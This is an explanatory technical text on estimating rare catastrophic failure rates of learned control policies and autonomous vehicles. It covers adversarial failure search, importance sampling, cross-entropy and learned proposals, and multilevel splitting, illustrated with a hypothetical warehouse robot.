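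If f were known, the fastest search would repeatedly test the situation with the highest f. But f has to be learned, and the final agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples. The typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes after training for nearly 300,000, so another 300,000 episodes would have contained only about three falls. Uesato and colleagues instead trained a neural network on episodes already recorded during the agent's training. The network predicted the probability of failure from the starting situation, how far training had progressed, and how much random exploration the agent was using. They left out the very beginning of training, when the agent failed constantly.

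Each search for a failure drew 1,000 ordinary situations for driving, or 10,000 for the humanoid, and used the network to score them all. It then ran one real episode from the situation with the highest score. If the agent survived, the search repeated these steps with a new set. Scoring a situation takes much less computation than running an episode, so scoring thousands of candidates adds little to the total.

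Estimating p takes more care, because these situations are much more dangerous than ordinary ones. The estimator draws a situation x as it would occur in use, and keeps it for testing with probability √f(x). After T tests, with C = 1 for a failure and C = 0 otherwise, the estimate is

p ≈ (average of √f over ordinary situations) × (1/T) × sum of C / √f(x).

A situation with f = 0.01 has a 1 in 10 chance of selection, and a failure there counts 10 times. For f = 0.0001, the chance is 1 in 100 and a failure counts 100 times. The factors of 10 and 100 are importance weights, up to a common constant, that correct for the biased selection. Selecting situations in proportion to the square root of f minimises the variance of the estimate when outcomes are random even for a fixed starting situation.

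| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Median episodes to a first failure, plain sampling | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Median episodes to a first failure, learned predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Episodes for an estimate within a factor of 3, plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes for an estimate within a factor of 3, learned predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The medians are over five agents per task. The estimates in the lower rows are within a factor of 3 of the true value 95 percent of the time. For the humanoid, the expected time to find a first failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, not counting the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor. The exact number of candidates mattered little. The median humanoid search took 173 episodes with a tenth as many candidates per test, and 11 episodes with ten times as many.

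A simpler search, which retried the situations that had caused failures in training, took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure on the humanoid. It found no failures for one of the five agents, because an agent can learn to handle every situation it once failed in and still fail in others.

The predictor speeds up the search for a first humanoid failure about 3,100-fold, but it speeds up estimation of the failure rate only 34-fold. A search can stop at any failure, while an estimate has to include every kind of failure in proportion to how often it occurs. If the predictor gives a group of failures a score near zero, the estimator rarely tests that group, which is called a *missed failure region*. Over many repeated evaluations, the rare test that hits the region would be weighted heavily enough to correct the average. A single evaluation usually includes no such test, so its estimate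 is too low.

Uesato and colleagues argue that their estimates could not have been so accurate if the predictor had badly underestimated the chance of any important kind of failure. They could check the accuracy because they had also run 20 million plain episodes on the humanoid, which the method is meant to make unnecessary. They suggest running plain sampling alongside the method, which at most doubles the number of episodes, and using the plain sampling estimate if it finds at least several failures.

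They also used the estimator to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at regular intervals during training. Under plain sampling, 36 of the 50 never failed, so choosing among those 36 meant choosing at random. With the learned estimator, they soon found the weak versions and chose one that was more than three times as reliable as the plain-sampling choice. Reliability did not improve steadily over training, so simply taking the latest version would not have been a good substitute.

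This approach assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. In the simplest case, the failure probability is a product g(x) × h, where g(x) is the difficulty of situation x and h is the weakness of the agent. An agent that fails a thousand times as often then provides a thousand times as many examples of difficult situations. Misjudging h changes neither the ranking of situations nor the final estimate.

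The assumption fails if the final agent has a weakness that the earlier ones lacked. Suppose early versions of the warehouse robot hit racks because they took corners too fast. The final version slows down at corners but takes a shortcut through a narrow gap that the early versions never used. The predictor will direct the tests to the corners, and they may never cover the gap.

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, give some idea of how well failures transfer between related systems. They use a substitute that is easier to test, such as a simulator, to guide tests of the target system, and reduce its influence where the two disagree. In one driving task, the substitute's results in failure regions had an average correlation of only about 0.15 with a model of the target's results. In a task that paired real road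 images with synthetic copies, the correlation was about 0.5, and adding the substitute raised the share of failures that their model recognised from 0.18 to 0.49. None of these pairs consists of an early and a late version of one agent, so the low correlation does not refute Uesato and colleagues' assumption, but it is a reason to check that assumption for each new system.

### A commercial truck

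Until recently, researchers had tried adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based sampling mostly on simple academic driving programs. In July 2026, Warner, Eddy and colleagues applied both to a commercial self-driving truck system in simulation (*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*). Some of these researchers work at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks.

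In the scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a highway. The search adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position, and a failure is a collision between the two. Ordinary errors follow a bell curve that widens with distance. Its width represents the worst accuracy that a safety specification would allow, not the measured accuracy of a real sensor.

| Method | Episodes evaluated | Episodes ending in collision | Computing cost per collision |
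|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0 | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6 percent | $0.023 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1 percent | $0.518 |

The two searches had also trained for 1,000 episodes each. A standard academic driver model crashed in 40.1 percent of episodes under plain sampling, so the commercial system was a much harder target.

Adaptive stress testing needed far less computation than the diffusion model to produce a collision, but its collisions resembled one another and required much less likely errors. Its error sequences had an average log-probability of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for the diffusion model. Its adversary also added sideways errors that did not contribute to the crash. The same adversary caused a collision in all 200 further episodes in which the other vehicle cut in 5 metres nearer or farther away.

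The diffusion model produced nine collisions. In four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planning software, and those five are more useful to a developer than hundreds of collisions of one contrived kind.

None of these percentages estimates how often the truck would crash on the road. By the rule of three, 2,000 episodes without a collision put the collision rate below about 0.0015, but only for this manoeuvre and the assumed level of sensor error.

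### What a found failure shows

A found failure shows that the policy can fail, at least in the simulator. It gives a lower bound on p only if the engineers know how often the situation occurs in use. If a type of situation occurs in a fraction q of episodes, and the policy fails in a fraction r of those, then

p ≥ q × r.

Suppose a search finds that the warehouse robot can bring down a rack when it carries a tall load over a wet floor in a narrow aisle. In repeated runs this happens half the time, and according to the warehouse's records the situation comes up in 1 episode in 250,000. Then p is at least 0.000002. At 1,000,000 per catastrophe, the CVaR of the worst 1 percent is at least about 204, far over the budget of 5. Verifying that the robot met the CVaR limit would have taken 300 million clean episodes, but one well-understood failure is enough to show that it does not. The same failure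 shows only that the expected cost is at least 4, so whether the robot meets the expected-cost limit remains undecided.

The situation has to be a type that can recur. An exact sequence of sensor errors has a probability density, not a probability, and will practically never happen again. Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one near-collision. Densities can help rank failures, but converting one into a rate requires knowing how large a range of similar sequences also ends in failure. Finding more failures doesn't mean that p is larger, since a thousand of them may be variations on one situation that hardly ever arises.

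### What an empty search shows

When a search finds nothing, the policy may be safe or the search may be weak. Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters and found no near-collision in 82 of them. They write that they could not tell whether no near-collision was reachable in those encounters or the algorithm had missed one.

An empty search is worth only as much as its *power*, the probability that it would have found a failure if there was one to find. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the policy has a failure of the kind in question, and let w be the power. After an empty search, the probability that it has one is

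π(1 − w) / (π(1 − w) + 1 − π).

Suppose the engineers know that they have either the robot that brings down a rack once in 100,000 episodes or an otherwise identical robot that is harmless, and consider the two equally likely. A search with 80 percent power would miss the dangerous robot one time in five. If the search finds nothing, the probability that they have the dangerous robot is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 1 in 6.

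| Test that finds nothing | Power | Remaining chance of the dangerous robot |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 plain episodes | 9.5 percent | 48 percent |
| Weak search | 50 percent | 33 percent |
| Good search | 80 percent | 17 percent |
| Excellent search | 99 percent | 1 percent |

These are probabilities that the robot has the fault, not that an episode ends in catastrophe. The starting odds matter as much as the power. If the engineers were 90 percent sure that the robot was dangerous, a search with 80 percent power that found nothing would still leave them 64 percent sure.

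Repeating the search helps only if the second attempt can find failures the first one missed. Two independent searches with 80 percent power each would reduce the 1 in 6 to about 1 in 26, but two runs of the same program with the same severity score would probably miss the same failures.

The power of plain sampling can be calculated from p and the number of episodes, but no such calculation works for an optimised search, whose power can depend on its settings. When Warner and colleagues tuned adaptive stress testing for a truck, learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.0003 produced collisions in 96 percent of training episodes, while 0.00005 and 0.001 produced them in 3 percent. With a safer truck, the two less effective rates might have produced no collisions.

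### Measuring power with planted failures

Engineers can estimate a search's power by planting failures and measuring the share it finds. They alter copies of the policy so that each fails in some rare situation, then give the copies to people who run the search without knowing what the alterations are.

If the search finds 16 of 20 planted failures, its estimated detection rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 56 to 94 percent. If the real policy had a 50 percent chance of containing a failure before the search, and the search finds none, the remaining chance could be from about 5 to 31 percent. Planting more failures would narrow this range.

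Software engineers have long tested their tests this way, and call it mutation testing. Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) adapted it to reinforcement learning in *μPRL*. They searched 2,787 posts, mainly from programmers' forums, for mistakes developers really make, such as training for too few episodes or choosing a poor discount factor. They built eight kinds of mistake into a tool that produces faulty agents, and tried it on four tasks, including a lunar lander and a humanoid. Using the faulty agents, they could distinguish strong test generators from weak ones. But an agent with too little training probably fails in many situations, so its failures are easier to find than one rare failure in an otherwise excellent policy.

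Testing a search on planted failures can greatly exaggerate its ability to find real ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) tested eight fuzzers, programs that look for bugs by feeding software many altered inputs. In more than 80 years of processor time, the fuzzers together found 828 of the 978 bugs planted in one set of test programs, but none of the 50 known natural bugs in the programs under test. The planted bugs tended to be closer than the natural ones to the code that the fuzzers reached most easily.

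If the search has a power of 85 percent, as estimated from the planted bugs, finding nothing would reduce even odds to about 13 percent. But missing all 50 natural bugs implies a power of at most about 6 percent by the rule of three, if the bugs are independent. An empty search would then leave the odds almost unchanged. For the warehouse, a fairer test would include rare failures that arose naturally in earlier policies. Those failures would also be a biased sample because existing methods were able to find them, as Bundt and colleagues point out for software.

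Engineers can also use the test record to estimate how much remains undiscovered. *STADS* (2018) treats types of program behaviour like species in a wildlife survey. If 20 types have appeared exactly once in 10,000 tests, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test shows a new type is 20/10,000, or 0.002. When no test has exposed an error, this estimate also serves as an upper bound on the probability that the next test exposes one. That probability applies to inputs generated by the fuzzer, so it gives little information about p if those inputs differ from the ones in use.

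*Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (2026) starts from a list of safety requirements, each with a region of situations that might violate it. Its score after k tests is the total severity weight of the requirements whose regions no test has reached. Engineers can calculate in advance how many tests will bring the expected score below a target. The score does not measure how often the untested situations occur.

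## Importance sampling: testing dangerous cases more often and reweighting them

Like a failure search, importance sampling runs dangerous situations more often than they occur in use, but it does so by a known factor and then corrects for it. If a situation comes up a thousand times as often in the test as in use, each failure there counts as a thousandth of a failure. Uesato and colleagues' estimate for the humanoid applied this correction to starting situations, but the same correction works for anything random in an episode.

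### The estimator

Let x stand for everything random in an episode, such as the starting situation, the sensor errors and the movements of other people. P(x) is the probability of x in use, and F(x) is 1 if the episode ends in catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

p = sum over x of P(x) F(x).

Plain sampling draws x from P. Importance sampling draws it from another distribution, the proposal Q, and multiplies each result by the importance weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). After n episodes,

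estimate = (1/n) × sum of w(x) F(x) over the n episodes.

This estimate has no bias, because the average value of one term is

sum over x of Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × F(x) = sum over x of P(x) F(x) = p.

The test distribution Q cancels out of the estimate's expected value only if it gives some probability to every failure that can happen in use. If Q gives some failures no probability, the estimate leaves them out however long the test runs.

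The choice of Q does affect the variance, which is

(1/n) × [ sum over x of P(x) w(x) F(x) − p² ].

The largest contributions come from failures with large weights, which are the ones that occur much more often in use than in the test. The ideal proposal draws only failures, in proportion to how often they occur in use:

Q*(x) = P(x) F(x) / p.

The ideal sampling distribution, Q*, produces only failures, each with probability Q*(x) = P(x)/p, where p is the probability of failure under P. Every sampled episode then contributes a weight of P(x)/Q*(x) = p, so the estimate has zero variance and a single episode is enough. But calculating the weight requires knowing p, which is the quantity being estimated. Practical methods therefore approximate Q*, based on what the engineers know about the system or on failures they have already found.

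### A wet ramp

Suppose the warehouse engineers believe that their robot brings down racks only on a loading ramp, and only when the ramp is wet. The robot meets the wet ramp in 1 episode in 10,000 and fails there 1 time in 10, so p = 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.00001. The engineers design a test in which half the episodes include the wet ramp and the other half are ordinary episodes without it. The weights are

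- 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 for an episode with the wet ramp
- 0.9999/0.5 ≈ 2 for any other episode.

In 1,000 test episodes, the robot crosses the wet ramp about 500 times and brings down a rack about 50 times. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00001, which is correct.

All the failures have the same weight, so the relative error is that of plain sampling with a failure probability of 0.05:

√(0.95 / (1,000 × 0.05)) ≈ 14 percent.

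Plain sampling would need about 5 million episodes to do as well. At one episode a minute, that is about ten years of testing instead of 17 hours. The short test also shows that the expected cost clearly exceeds the budget, because catastrophes contribute about 10, with a standard error of 1.4, and the budget leaves room for only 3.

Using the wet ramp in every episode would reduce the relative error only from 14 to 9.5 percent, so keeping half of the episodes ordinary loses little precision.

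The calculation depends on knowing how often the ramp is wet. If it is wet twice as often as the engineers think, p is twice their estimate, and no number of test episodes will reveal the mistake, because the test determines how often the ramp is wet. Simulation studies depend in the same way on an assumed distribution of disturbances, which designers usually base on real-world data or expert judgment, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*.

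### Missed failure regions

Now suppose the engineers are wrong about the ramp. The failure probability is still 0.00001, but the ramp accounts for only 40 percent of it, because the robot fails there 1 time in 25. The other 60 percent comes from something nobody has considered, which is low sun shining through a loading door into the robot's camera. This happens in 1 episode in 50,000, and the robot then fails 3 times in 10.

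The engineers run the same test. About 20 racks fall on the ramp, so the estimate is 20 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.000004. Low sun occurs only in the 500 ordinary episodes, where the expected number of failures is 0.003.

| | 997 tests in 1,000 | 3 tests in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caused by the sun | 0 | 1 |
| Typical estimate (true value 0.00001) | 0.000004 | 0.002 |
| Standard error calculated from the test | 0.0000009 | 0.002 |

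The estimator is still unbiased, but the engineers' single test almost certainly gives a figure that is too low by nearly seven times the standard error estimated from that test.

The true standard error is about 0.00011, more than a hundred times what the engineers calculate and slightly worse than the 0.0001 that plain sampling gives with the same number of episodes. A plain test of 1,000 episodes would probably have found no failures, and the engineers would have known that they could only conclude that p was below 0.003. Instead, they have 20 failures and an error margin that is far too narrow. If they keep the ramp dry and repeat the test, they will probably see no failures and conclude that the expected cost is 2, when failures caused by the sun keep it at 8.

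The failures caused by the sun are a missed failure region. The proposal raised the number of failures per thousand episodes from 0.01 to 20, but all the extra failures were of the same kind. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns of the same problem in language models, where an estimate can collapse even when the proposal produces more failures.

### Hidden errors and an upper bound

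Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that the usual checks can miss such an error. In their example, x is a single number drawn from a standard bell curve, and the system fails if x is at least γ or at most −kγ, where k is between 0 and 3. The proposal is the same bell curve centred on γ. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially. But if the sample size grows only polynomially, the estimate settles on the probability of failures at or above γ alone, and the error calculated from the sample remains moderate.

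For example, with γ = 4 and k = 0.9, the upper failures have a probability of about 0.00003 and the lower ones about 0.00016. The proposal produces a lower failure only about once in 70 trillion draws. The test's estimate is therefore about a sixth of the true failure probability, yet every statistic from its sample looks normal.

Arief and colleagues address this by estimating an upper bound on p instead of p itself. This requires a geometric assumption, which they call orthogonal monotonicity, that if a case fails, every case at least as extreme in all respects also fails. On the warehouse ramp, the relevant quantities might be water depth and load weight. If the robot crosses safely with 4 millimetres of water and a 100-kilogram load, the assumption implies that it is also safe with less water and a lighter load.

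The method has two stages:

1. It runs a batch of cases, and each safe one rules out failure throughout a rectangle of milder cases. Everything outside these rectangles counts as a failure. A neural network learns a smoother boundary, which the method then adjusts until the network's safe region lies entirely inside the rectangles.
2. An optimiser finds the most likely case in each part of the enlarged failure region. Importance sampling with a bell curve centred on each of these points then estimates the probability of the whole region.

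The enlarged region contains every real failure, so its probability is at least p. A poor network makes the bound looser, but not wrong. If the sun's brightness were one of the measured quantities, untested bright cases would count as failures and the bound would include them. The bound would not account for brightness if the engineers left it out of the simulator.

In a two-dimensional test with two failure regions, a standard method found only one of them and underestimated the failure probability by about 50 percent, although its reported relative error was below 5 percent in most settings. The true value always fell between the new method's upper and lower bounds, even though the new method's first stage used samples from the standard one. Using the rectangles without the network gave upper bounds up to a hundred times looser.

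Arief and colleagues also simulated a car following another vehicle whose driver accelerates and brakes at random. They report that 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, are enough to check whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling. The check's relative error of about 1 percent is the error in estimating the bound, not the gap between the bound and the true crash probability, which is unknown here. They also describe the driving problem as only close to monotone, so strictly the guarantee does not cover it. A longer paper, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), extends the theory from bell curves to most distributions with thin tails, but keeps the geometric assumption. A robot that stops for a large puddle but drives through a small one would violate that assumption.

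### The number of samples a proposal needs

The quality of a proposal depends on how closely it matches the failures as they occur in use. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the mismatch:

D = average over failures of ln[ P(x | failure) / Q(x) ].

The average weights each failure by how often it occurs in use. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that the number of samples required is roughly

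n ≈ e^D.

The estimate's error is probably small relative to p if the sample size is many times this number. If the sample is many times smaller, the estimate is probably far too low, because the sample does not yet include the failures that account for most of p.

For plain sampling, Q is the same as P. Among failures, P(x | failure) is P(x)/p, so the ratio inside the logarithm is 1/p for every failure. Then D = ln(1/p) and e^D = 1/p, which is 100,000 episodes for the warehouse. This is the average wait for a single catastrophe, so estimates are only beginning to become informative at the threshold.

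In general, the ratio inside the logarithm is w(x)/p. In the original wet-ramp example, it is 0.0002/0.00001 = 20 for every failure, so the threshold falls from 100,000 episodes to 20.

The rule is unreliable when the weights of the failures differ widely. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem is informative only if the logarithms of the weights stay close to their average. With the sun included, the ratio is 20 for 40 percent of the failures and 200,000 for the rest, so the divergence is about 8.5 nats, which suggests that about 5,000 episodes would be enough. But a test of that many episodes has a 98.5 percent chance of containing no failure caused by the sun, and the engineers would need about 333,000 episodes to expect one.

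Chatterjee and Diaconis also acknowledge that practitioners can rarely calculate D, because doing so requires detailed knowledge of the distribution they are trying to explore.

### Checking the weights

In practice, people judge an estimate by quantities they can compute from the sample, most commonly the sample variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any chosen tolerance, there is one sample size by which an estimate will probably have passed this check, however hard the problem is. The sample size in their proof is astronomically large, so the theorem shows that the check's logic is flawed but doesn't predict when the check will fail.

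They suggest measuring the largest weight's share of the total weight, averaged over repeated samples. If one draw accounts for a fifth of the total, the sample is too small. But they also give an example where this test fails. Suppose a proposal chooses evenly among N cases, one of which has half the probability in use. Until the sample includes that case, all the weights are equal and the sample passes the test.

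A related measure is the *effective sample size*, which Li and colleagues calculate from the weighted results X = w(x)F(x):

ESS = (sum of X)² / (sum of X²).

The effective sample size (ESS) is roughly the number of equally weighted failures that would give the same precision. The relative standard error calculated from the sample is approximately √(1/ESS − 1/n). In the original ramp test, 50 equally weighted failures give an ESS of 50 and a relative error of 14 percent, as before.

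Effective sample size is useful for comparing proposals because a count of failures can be misleading. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, one proposal produced about half as many failures as another but had more than twice the effective sample size (1,942 against 892, from 10,000 draws), because the other proposal's failures had very uneven weights.

Effective sample size (ESS) does not detect a missed region, though. When the sun causes 60 percent of the failures, a typical test has 20 failures with equal weights and an ESS of 20. If a test includes a failure caused by the sun, that failure's weight of 2 is far larger than the other twenty weights of 0.0002 combined, and the ESS drops to about 1. ESS therefore gives a warning only in the 3 tests in 1,000 that have already found a failure caused by the sun.

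### Long episodes

The ramp example changes one fact about each episode. A simulator that adds a disturbance at every step changes hundreds. If s is the state of the simulation at a step and x is the disturbance, the weight of the whole episode is a product:

w = product over steps of P(x | s) / Q(x | s).

The simulator's own rules for moving between states appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the importance weight, so they cancel, but the mismatches at each step remain. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the divergences at each step add up, and each one multiplies the required number of samples.

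A proposal that is close to the true distribution of failures at every step can still be useless over a whole episode, because the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the total divergence. Suppose the two distributions differ by 0.05 nats per step, which for two bell curves of equal width puts their centres about a third of a standard deviation apart. Over 20 steps the total is 1 nat, which requires about e¹ ≈ 3 samples. Over 200 steps it is 10 nats, which requires about 22,000 samples, and over 400 steps it is 20 nats, which requires about 485 million.

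Importance sampling can be accurate even with many random inputs if the proposal has the right shape. Li and colleagues simulated waves driven by 2,000 random inputs and estimated the probability of an extreme wave height at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴, with an estimated relative error of about 0.8 percent from 10,000 samples. They first found the most likely way for the event to happen, then fitted the proposal to the curvature of the failure boundary around it. This method requires a smooth boundary, derivatives of the simulator's output, and a single most likely failure that dominates all the others. Li and colleagues say the last requirement is hard to verify in many dimensions, and if it isn't met, an error estimate from the same samples will not show the problem.

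### The cross-entropy method

When nobody knows where the failures are, the proposal has to come from samples. The cross-entropy method starts with a family of distributions, often bell curves, and looks for the member with the smallest divergence D. This amounts to maximising

sum of w(x) F(x) ln Q(x)

over the episodes run so far. For a bell curve, the solution is simply the weighted mean and variance of the failures.

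An early batch usually contains no failures, so the method begins with an easier target. In the warehouse, it would

1. run a batch of episodes and rank them by how far a rack tilted
2. treat the worst tenth, say, as failures
3. fit the proposal to those episodes, using their weights
4. draw a new batch from the fitted proposal, and repeat until the worst tenth consists of real catastrophes.

The method shifts the proposal towards whichever danger appears first. If a robot often tilts racks a little on the ramp, the proposal will move towards the ramp, even if sunlight causes more of the catastrophes. A single bell curve also can't cover two separate regions without covering the safe cases between them. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a test with three failure regions, in which adaptive methods easily overlook the third as failures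 become rarer. The paper's method uses several components with heavy tails, which reach distant regions sooner.

A proposal with thin tails can ruin the estimate even when there is only one failure region. Suppose x comes from a bell curve with variance 1, a failure is any x above some level, and the proposal is a bell curve with the same centre and variance 1/2. Li and colleagues show that the divergence is finite but the estimate's variance is infinite, because the weights grow without limit for more extreme failures. They found a similar mismatch when the cross-entropy method fits a bell curve to failures just beyond a distant threshold. The reported error is then small in most runs but occasionally very large.

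### Keeping some ordinary sampling

Uesato and colleagues suggested running plain sampling alongside their method. Engineers can also build this precaution into the proposal itself. If a fraction b of the episodes comes from P and the rest from a proposal S, then

Q(x) = bP(x) + (1 − b)S(x),

and no weight can exceed 1/b. Statisticians call this defensive importance sampling. The variance is then at most about 1/b times that of plain sampling.

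Because the weights have a known maximum, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, can also give an upper bound for any sample size. With probability at least 1 − β,

p ≤ estimate + √(2v ln(2/β)/n) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3b(n − 1)),

where v is the sample variance of the weighted results. This bound is valid even if S misses most of the failures.

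The wet-ramp test has nearly this form, with weights of at most 2, so the bound applies with b = 0.5. For 1,000 episodes and 95 percent confidence, the bound is about 0.017, while the estimate is 0.000004. Almost all of the bound comes from the last term, which accounts for failures not observed in the test. The bound is higher than the 0.003 that the rule of three gives for 1,000 clean episodes under plain sampling. The engineers would need about 5.7 million episodes to reduce the last term to the 0.000003 allowed by the expected-cost budget, compared with 1 million clean episodes under plain sampling.

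A sharper inequality would help only a little, because only the ordinary episodes provide evidence about situations nobody suspects, and the test has 500 of them. The original example needed far fewer episodes than plain sampling because it assumed that the robot never fails away from the ramp. Without that assumption, a guarantee requires about as many ordinary episodes as plain sampling does.

The gains Dietrich and colleagues measured are consistent with this. They tested a simulated quadrotor drone that violated its height limits with a probability of about 0.0137. After a million episodes, their method gave an upper bound of 0.0138, while plain sampling gave 0.0143. In a braking task with a failure probability of 0.00845, their bound approached the true value much faster than plain sampling's. Both failures are much more common than those in the warehouse example.

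### Proposals that depend on the state

A fixed proposal adds the same kinds of disturbance throughout an episode. A better one reacts to what is happening, for instance by making the floor slippery just as the robot turns with a heavy load. Let V(s) be the probability that an episode now in state s ends in catastrophe. If a disturbance x always leads from s to the same next state s′, the ideal proposal at each step is

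Q*(x | s) = P(x | s) × V(s′) / V(s).

The ideal proposal multiplies each disturbance's probability by the same factor by which that disturbance raises the danger, V. In the original ramp example, V is 0.00001 at the start and 0.1 on the wet ramp, 10,000 times higher. The ideal proposal therefore raises the probability of the wet ramp from 0.0001 to 1.

The weight for each step is V(s)/V(s′). Multiplying these weights over an episode cancels every intermediate value and leaves V at the start divided by V at the catastrophe, which is p/1. This is the zero-variance proposal again, written one step at a time, and it still depends on the unknown p. But V is a value function, and reinforcement learning has standard ways to approximate value functions from experience. A proposal built from an approximate V resembles the adversary in adaptive stress testing, except that it has to reproduce the whole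 range of failures instead of finding the most likely one.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tried two versions of this idea. One learns V, and the other adjusts the proposal directly to reduce the divergence. The test system was a controller that balances a pendulum against random pushes over 20 steps. It failed about twice in 100,000 episodes, and the pendulum could fall left or right.

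With 50,000 episodes, plain sampling had an average error of 103 percent. The direct version with a single proposal had an average error of 51 percent and almost always found only one direction of fall. Its ten runs were all too low by about half, with a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points, so repeating the test would have made an engineer more confident in the wrong answer.

Using two proposals together reduced the error to 10 percent, because one mostly produced falls to the left and the other falls to the right. The weight of each episode is then P(x) divided by the average probability of x under the two proposals. This worked for a pendulum with two ways to fall, but in a new system nobody knows how many proposals to use. Adding ordinary sampling to the mixture did not help, probably because the ordinary episodes never included a failure. Initial experiments with many disturbances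 per step failed.

Accelerated Policy Evaluation also treats the environment as an adversary, but updates its estimate of V after every step instead of waiting for the episode to end. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) first tried it in a small grid world with a failure probability of about 0.004. The estimate settled after 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling.

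A harder test involved a car turning left across traffic, with a crash probability of 0.0000017. Under the learned adversary, 75 percent of the episodes ended in a crash, and the estimate converged after about 1,000 episodes. Plain sampling would need about 1.8 million episodes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one crash. However, the standard deviation across the five runs was 0.0000029, larger than the crash probability, so a single run might get even the order of magnitude wrong. On a lunar lander that failed about once in 770 attempts, estimates from plain sampling had a third of the spread of those from the learned adversary.

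The cross-entropy method did worse on the left turn. It produced crashes even more often than the learned adversary, yet its estimate was close to zero in all five runs. Xu and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on a subset of the possible crashes.

SPAIS, a more recent method from the same Stanford group as Corso and colleagues' work, counts near misses as partial failures so that it can start learning before the first real failure. It keeps a set of episodes, generates a new candidate for each, and replaces the old episode with a probability that depends on the ratio of their weights. It then trains the proposal on the resulting set. The weights therefore influence which episodes it learns from, but no single enormous weight can dominate the training.

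The 2024 study that introduced SPAIS compared it with three other methods on four simulated systems. Each method used 50,000 episodes per trial. The figures are errors averaged over ten trials, as percentages of the true failure probability.

| System | Steps | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | Corso and colleagues | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 0.000020 | 81 | 53 | 47 | 6 |
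| Car at a crosswalk | 100 | 0.000059 | 28 | 22 | 41 | 9 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 0.000022 | 54 | 26 | 91 | 18 |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 200 | 0.000066 | 74 | 113 | 94 | 9 |

SPAIS was the most accurate on all four. To match it, plain sampling would need roughly 200 times as many episodes for the pendulum and 20 times as many for the F-16. A learned proposal can do worse than plain sampling, as both older methods did on the F-16. The cross-entropy method again found only one direction of fall for the pendulum, and for the aircraft it favoured intruders approaching from below.

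The "true" values come from 10 million plain episodes, which would contain only about 200 pendulum failures. Their relative error is therefore about 7 percent, so this comparison can't reliably detect an error as small as 6 percent. Plain sampling can check the estimates in the table only because every system there fails often enough. For a system that fails once in a billion episodes, the same check would take about 200 billion episodes, and a missed failure region could go unnoticed.

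## Estimating from near misses: splitting and extreme value theory

Plain sampling records only whether a rack fell, but a rack that tilted ten degrees and settled back is also evidence about how often racks fall. Multilevel splitting and extreme value theory both use such near misses, so both need a severity score that ranks episodes by danger. Splitting needs a simulator because it starts new simulations from the worst episodes so far. Extreme value theory fits a curve to the worst episodes already recorded and extends it to levels nobody has observed, so it also works on logs from real operation. Researchers have applied both to language models, using extreme value theory to make forecasts across user queries and splitting inside a network's activations.

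### Multilevel splitting

Splitting breaks a rare event into a series of milestones, each fairly likely once an episode has reached the one before. Let S be the severity score of an episode, and let L₁, L₂, …, L_K be rising levels of it, the last of which is the catastrophe. Then

p = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ | S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ L_K | S ≥ L_(K−1)).

The product is exact for any set of levels, because an episode that reaches one level has also passed all the lower ones. Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris published the idea in 1951, in a paper on particle transmission. Modern versions choose the levels as they go. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use this procedure:

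1. Draw N cases as they would occur in use, run them, and record their scores.
2. Raise the level to the score that only the worst tenth of the cases reach.
3. Discard the other nine tenths, and copy the survivors at random until there are N cases again.
4. Perturb each copy by changing its random inputs slightly and running it again. Keep the change only if the score is still at or above the level.
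5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches the catastrophe, then multiply the fractions that survived.

If the changed case in step 4 is half as likely in use as the old one, the program accepts the change only half the time. This keeps the cases in the proportions in which they would occur in use, so splitting needs no importance weights or proposal distribution. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, splitting also works better with many random inputs than methods that need an explicit distribution.

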